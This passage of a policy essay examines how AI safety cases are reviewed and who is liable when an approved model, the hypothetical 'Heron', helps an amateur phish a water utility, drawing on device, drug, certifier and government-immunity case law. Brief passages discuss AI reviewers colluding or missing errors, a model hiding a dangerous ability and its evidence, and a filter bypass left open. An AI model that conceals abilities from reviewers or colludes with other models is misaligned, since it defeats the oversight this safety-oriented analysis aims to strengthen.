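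Fees also make a regulator's budget depend on the industry. If one company paid half the fees and threatened to move abroad, an official might hesitate to reject its next model. Part of the budget should therefore come from taxes, even if developers could pay for all of it.

Higher pay would help with recruitment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a private non-profit body with legal powers could pay more than the government does, as the body that oversees American financial auditors already can. But no public body is likely to match what a successful AI company pays in shares. The British institute has attracted people from those companies anyway, by offering them a mission, early access to models and freedom to operate.

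Many of the candidates already own such shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under review, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. A recent Northgate engineer could then explain how the company trains its models without deciding whether Heron passes. This seems a reasonable compromise for a narrow technical job, provided the lead auditor knows enough to question the engineer's answers.

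Kratsios also wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". Secondments are quick to arrange, and people who come straight from a developer know the newest methods. But someone on a one-year secondment from Northgate would have a strong reason not to annoy Northgate, and a secondee from its main competitor might be biased against it. Secondees could teach, build tests, or review companies in which they have no stake.

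University researchers may be a better source of reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income. The DeepMind review suggests that an experienced reviewer first explain some past examples. The team would then practise on a small safety case that others have already reviewed and compare its findings with those of the earlier reviewers. The teams would still need experienced leaders, who are harder to train quickly.

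Private firms could grow faster than a government office, and accreditation could keep out the worst of them. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certificates with specialties such as biosecurity. But it may be hard to make such firms financially independent. In other fields, rules treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. If a specialist firm earned all its income equally from five frontier developers, each would provide 20%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could also work for other kinds of clients. A more direct solution would be for the official to assign the work and pay for it out of a levy.

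### Saving reviewers' time

The cheapest improvement is to turn away incomplete safety cases before review starts. In a day, a junior staff member could check that a case contains the basic material that Barrett and colleagues had to supply themselves, such as a definition of the harm and a description of the system.

Standard templates could save more time. Much of a safety case could eventually come from a library of ready-made arguments, each with a list of conditions that must hold. If experts had already examined the argument that practice tasks can stand in for real control software, Northgate's reviewer would only have to check whether its conditions held for Heron. But an error in a template would appear in every safety case that used it. Companies might also learn to fill in the form without thinking about their own system, as seems to have happened with the Nimrod's safety case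 even without a template. Someone other than the developers should maintain the library, and reviewers should be free to challenge a standard argument.

AI systems could do some of the reading, such as comparing a safety case with thousands of pages of test records or looking for claims that have changed between versions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise records that are too sensitive to show to a human auditor. They expect automation to lower costs, but think auditors may have to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

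Anthropic has already used AI in its own safety work to scan the environments in which it trained Claude Opus 4.6 for anything that might reward the model for seeking power. When METR asked about the results, Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. A human check suggested that the missed environments were no more worrying than the rest. METR recommended using several different models for important scans and having people verify their judgements, in case one model missed something or models colluded.

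Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a safety case. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of the errors. If they trained on similar data and miss the same errors, that figure could reach 20%, and their agreement would give the official false confidence. Planting known errors in test cases would show how often the models miss the same ones, and how much human checking is still needed.

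The most capable models come from the companies that submit safety cases, so a reviewer who wants the best AI tool may have to use one made by the company under review or by a competitor. Northgate shouldn't be able to see what the reviewer asks the tool or change the tool during the review. Heron should not assess any part of its own safety case, because a model hiding a dangerous ability would have a reason to hide the evidence too.

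## Who answers for an approved deployment

Suppose the official eventually approves a public release of Heron, Northgate's model. In the fourth month, an amateur with a subscription asks Heron to write an urgent notice from a water utility's IT department, emails it to the staff and gets an employee's password. The amateur uses it to shut down the treatment equipment, and about 300 people fall ill. Investigators later find that the developer, the reviewer and the official each made a mistake.

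Northgate's staff had known for five weeks that requests worded this way got past the email filter, but had left the fix for the next regular update. The reviewer had both the safety case, which described an experiment with 300 amateurs, and the payment records, which showed only 180. The official was supposed to wait for test results on the final version, but signed three days before they arrived. The official had also accepted, in writing, a small residual risk from deceptive emails.

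### The developer

Northgate will probably argue that the victims can't sue over a product the government approved. Two Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, suggest that whether this argument succeeds depends mostly on the wording of the statute.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) would help Northgate. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996, and he sued the manufacturer under New York law. The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review of medical devices. The device statute stops states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court decided that awarding damages under state law would impose such a requirement, so the approval blocked the suit.

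It mattered how thoroughly the FDA had reviewed a device. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval, or about eight months' work for one person, which is also the estimate for two rounds of review of one AI safety case. But most new devices went through a lighter process, in which the FDA only checked that they were similar enough to an existing device. In 2005 it let 3,148 devices onto the market that way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Court had already ruled in 1996 that the lighter process did not block ordinary negligence suits. So even if Congress copied the device statute for AI, a quick government test of Heron might not protect Northgate from such suits.

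The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost a forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which did not specifically warn about that method. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, less an earlier settlement, against the manufacturer, Wyeth, and the Court upheld the verdict.

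Congress had not written a clause for drugs like the one for devices. Wyeth could also have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and there had been at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. The Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times". It gave little weight to an FDA statement that such lawsuits interfered with the agency's work, because Congress had not authorised the agency to override state law.

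Northgate's position looks more like Wyeth's than Medtronic's. No federal statute provides for the approval of AI models, so an informal clearance like the one GPT-5.6 received in 2026 would probably only be evidence that the company had been careful. The five-week delay would be hard to defend. The official had authorised several changes in advance, including a stricter email filter, so Northgate can't say it was waiting for permission.

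Northgate's better argument is that a criminal caused the harm. The jury in Levine's case rejected the argument that the clinician's mistakes relieved Wyeth of responsibility, but a court may see a deliberate crime differently. Another company might share the blame if the intruder had reached Heron through its product. De Mooy points out that current policies attach duties to individual models, and wants whoever combines models and tools into a larger system to be accountable too.

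#### Why approval doesn't transfer the duty

In aviation, the manufacturer and operator must ensure that an aircraft meets the safety rules, and the regulator enforces those rules. Lord Cullen's offshore safety cases follow the same principle. The principle makes sense for AI too, because Northgate keeps learning about Heron after the official has signed. If approval ended Northgate's responsibility, the company would have less reason to look for new problems.

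The argument for a legal shield, as Justice Scalia put it in Riegel's case, is that a jury sees the harm done by a dangerous design but not the patients who benefited from it, because they are not in court. Utilities that used Heron to repair their systems would be absent too. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices, and probably hadn't meant to leave them with nothing. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may miss a product's problems.

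Ginsburg's argument seems stronger for AI, because reviewers understand AI systems less well than the FDA understands a catheter. The judge at Levine's trial took a reasonable middle course by telling the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate.

If Congress did want a liability shield, the official's conditions would become more important. The device statute still lets a state provide damages when a company has broken federal rules. With a similar exception for AI, victims could sue a company that violated a precise condition, such as a requirement to repair a known bypass within seven days.

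### The reviewer

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. European law required a notified body, a private organisation that checks medical device makers, to assess PIP's quality system and design documents. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which carried out these assessments from 1997 to 2010. PIP went bankrupt after the French authorities discovered the fraud, and thousands of women sued TÜV instead.

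TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and before each one PIP switched to the approved silicone and hid all traces of the unapproved silicone, according to *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV maintains that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

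But a French appeal court found that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" in PIP's accounts between the amount of approved gel the company had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Heron's reviewer missed a similar clue in the payment records.

Courts disagreed for more than a decade about what TÜV owed the women.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
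|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not at fault |
| 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | No general duty to make surprise visits, but a duty to act on warning signs |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 decision |
| 2020 | Bundesgerichtshof, Germany | Liability to patients possible, case sent back |
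| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable in a separate group of cases |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV had failed in its duties, but parts of the 2021 decisions were wrong |

After the first judgment, TÜV paid 1,700 women €3,400 each while experts assessed their injuries, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The 2015 decision would have made them pay it back, as Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) explains. In February 2021 the court in Aix admitted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205, whose documents did not show they had received the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). At the €3,000 each that DW reports, TÜV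 owed about €40 million.

#### What the reviewer had to check

The courts disagreed mainly about how far a certifier has to look beyond what its client shows it. Lower German courts held that TÜV had to inspect only PIP's quality system, not the materials it used, according to the law firm Noerr. The EU court mostly agreed, holding that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment*, 2017). But when there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body has to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.

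The EU court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left it to each country to decide when patients can sue. The German court then ruled that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get its implants onto the market, not to protect patients. It held that they might still sue TÜV because the law on medical devices was meant to protect them. A reviewer of AI models could similarly owe a legal duty to people who have never heard of it, even if its contract mentions only the developer.

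The French courts also had to decide when TÜV should have caught the fraud. The Cour de cassation (2023) reviewed an appeal decision that held TÜV responsible, because of its failings, for certified implants from April 2001 onwards. The appeal court had also found that the fraud began only in late 2002, and that TÜV should have spotted the inconsistent accounts at an audit in November 2004. A reviewer can't reasonably answer for harm that happened before there was anything to find. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Cour de cassation ruled that the certifier could be liable for not making surprise visits or inspections prompted by the facts.

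These rulings would not bind an American court, which would apply state negligence law to a private reviewer. But the EU court's rule seems about right for AI. A gap of 120 people in an important experiment warranted at least a phone call from Heron's reviewer, though the reviewer did not have to assume that Northgate was lying.

A reviewer that answers only for warning signs in its own files has a reason to ask for fewer files. The terms of appointment should therefore list the records the reviewer must obtain and compare. For Heron, these would include payments to test participants and the experiment logs.

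Another problem is that a reviewer that earns $1 million from an audit can't pay the damages from a national disaster. Unlimited liability would probably drive reviewers away, starting with nonprofits such as METR. A legal cap backed by compulsory insurance would let them keep working, and the cap could be made not to apply if the reviewer knowingly signed something false. The insurer would also have a reason to check how carefully the reviewer worked.

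### The official

People harmed by a federal employee's negligence can often sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act has an exception for a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgement. The exception applies even if the official abused that discretion.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could be sued for negligently certifying aircraft. After fires on two aircraft, victims' families and others argued that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had negligently certified a lavatory waste bin and a cabin heater that broke its rules. There was no sign anyone from the agency had inspected either part. The FAA had too few engineers to check everything, so it relied on manufacturers and made spot checks. The Court held that deciding how much to check is a policy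 choice about limited resources, and that the plaintiffs could not sue over that choice or over how inspectors carried it out.

A later case limited the exception. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when an oral polio vaccine left him almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that its rules required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue. Under that decision, the exception does not apply if a statute, regulation or policy prescribed exactly what the official had to do. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy.

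The official who approved Heron accepted the email risk after weighing it against the benefits, and the government would almost certainly be immune from liability for that decision. Signing the approval before the required results arrived is more like Berkovitz's case. The victims could probably overcome the exception, but they would still have to show that a private person would be liable under state law for similar conduct, and that the missing results would have changed the decision.

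The outcome is less clear if the official had the results but misread them. Under *Berkovitz*, it depends on whether the decision allowed for a policy choice. If the rules said that no more than 1 mock attack in 1,000 may succeed, and the official approved Heron after 5 in 1,000 had succeeded, the official had little policy to weigh. If the rules required only "acceptable risk", the government would probably be immune.

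This gives agencies an incentive to keep their rules vague, because precise rules make them easier to sue. *Berkovitz* covers mandatory policies as well as published regulations, but if the framework is secret, victims can hardly show that an official skipped a step, because they can't find out what the steps were. Government reviewers get some of the same protection, so victims would find it harder to sue a federal testing office than a private firm that made the same mistake.

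#### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Officials are also politically accountable, and people blame them more for approving a harmful deployment than for delaying a useful one. If 300 people fall ill, there will be hearings and photographs. If the official delays Heron for a month and a utility misses a flaw in its own systems as a result, probably nobody will connect the two.

An example with invented figures shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage, and another month of testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $5 million of damage on average, while utilities would lose $8 million worth of help during the delay. The official should therefore release Heron now. But an official who expects twice as much blame for harm as for delay would count the $5 million as $10 million and wait.

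Superiors who want models released quickly, as the White House did in 2026, can create the opposite pressure. An official whose superiors count the $8 million cost of delay double would treat it as $16 million, and would release Heron even if more testing would save $12 million. The imbalance therefore depends on who can dismiss the official. Publishing an estimate of both costs with each decision would at least let others see which one the official had favoured.

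### How each party can blame the others

| What went wrong | Who would answer in court | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate left a known bypass open for five weeks | Northgate | The official had approved the filter |
| Nobody compared the number of participants with the payments | The reviewer, on the French courts' reasoning | Northgate supplied false figures |
| The official signed without the final results | The government, if the rule was mandatory | The results would have changed nothing |
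| The official accepted the email risk | Probably nobody | The reviewer had called the risk small |

Each of these defences could be partly true. Because the work was divided, three parties had a chance to stop Heron, but each also had a reason to expect the others to do it, as with the Nimrod. In court the three would spend years arguing about their shares of the liability. If Northgate went bankrupt, as PIP did, the victims would have to pursue a reviewer who had never sold them anything.

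Victims would fare worst if Congress gave approved models a liability shield like the one for medical devices and made a federal office the reviewer, while letting the official keep wide discretion. The developer would then be protected under *Riegel* and the government under *Varig*, leaving victims to sue an amateur who couldn't pay damages. Any law that shields approved models should therefore set up a compensation fund paid for by developers. Congress created a similar no-fault scheme for vaccines in 1986, later financed by a tax on each dose.

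### Making someone answer

The simplest remedy is to settle who answers for what before the release. Northgate could sign a statement that its evidence is complete and true, and the reviewer could sign a list of the checks it made. The official would name each remaining risk and sign to accept it. After the break-in, investigators would start from these three documents. Officials who sign may become too cautious, so the law should protect them from dismissal for decisions they made by the proper procedure and explained honestly.

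Written reasons and published reviews would show whether the explanation was honest. If the reviewer's dissenting member had warned about the emails and the official had ignored the warning without comment, the public should know. The official should be free to disagree with a dissent but should have to explain why.

De Mooy proposes judging the secret American framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. Each answer De Mooy wants has a drawback.

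| Question | What De Mooy wants | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of dangerous ability and a stated standard of evidence | Developers may build models that fall just short of the standard |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | A short-staffed office would let dangerous models through |
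| Who decides who gets early access? | Published criteria for the list of organisations, which had roughly 100 names in August | The names would tell thieves where to find the model |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | The reasons may explain how to misuse the model |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | News of a restriction advertises the model's abilities |

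The security objections are real, but they can mostly be met by delaying or redacting what is published. De Mooy would classify the technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. For Heron, the official could publish the decision at once and hold back the description of the email bypass until Northgate had closed it. A congressional committee with security clearance could check for favouritism by reviewing the full list of organisations with early access, while the public saw only the selection criteria and the number of organisations.

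Releasing a model automatically when the review deadline passes is more doubtful. It would stop officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but it conflicts with requiring the developer to show that its model is safe. Northgate might also answer questions slowly until the deadline passes. The clock should stop whenever the developer owes the reviewer an answer, and the rule should not apply to published weights.

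#### Appeals and courts

An appeal has to go to someone who did not make the decision. Since the NSA director decides which models the June 2026 order covers, an appeal inside the NSA would be worth little. An appeal would also need to be fast, because the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 19 days, and an ordinary appeal would hardly have started by then. A small panel with security clearances could perhaps decide within a week whether to keep a restriction in place while it heard the full case.

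Judges can cancel an unlawful decision before it does more harm, which a damages suit can't do. They could check whether the official had legal authority, followed the required steps and gave reasons that fit the evidence, without having to work out for themselves whether Heron is dangerous. They could also read classified material in private. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review whichever power the government uses to restrict a model. Covering every power is important because export control law exempts most decisions from the usual court review.

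Most of these proposals protect developers from restrictions. If only Northgate can appeal, the official risks a court case by refusing Heron but not by approving it, which pushes decisions towards approval. Water utilities should be able to challenge an approval too, perhaps by asking a second reviewer to examine a specific defeater. To prevent long delays, the release could go ahead during the challenge unless the panel found a serious risk of irreversible harm.

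#### Reports to the legislature

The Center for American Progress also wants hearings on the events of 2026, and a law that lets a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and possibly a power for Congress to override the decision. An override might be hard to use, because since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has had to pass a law to reverse an executive decision, and the president can veto that law. A president who had restricted a company's model for political reasons would presumably veto it. It would be better to let every restriction lapse after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it. Congress is slow, though, and a real danger could outlast the deadline, so a court should be able to grant short extensions based on evidence.

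Regular reports would help legislators only if officials sent them. De Mooy suggests a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress when the reviewing authority misses a report, a public log of any extensions, and an expiry or renewal vote if the authority keeps missing reports. The expiry would get officials' attention, but it could also leave the country with no review because of missed reports. An inspector general with access to the records could write the missing report instead.
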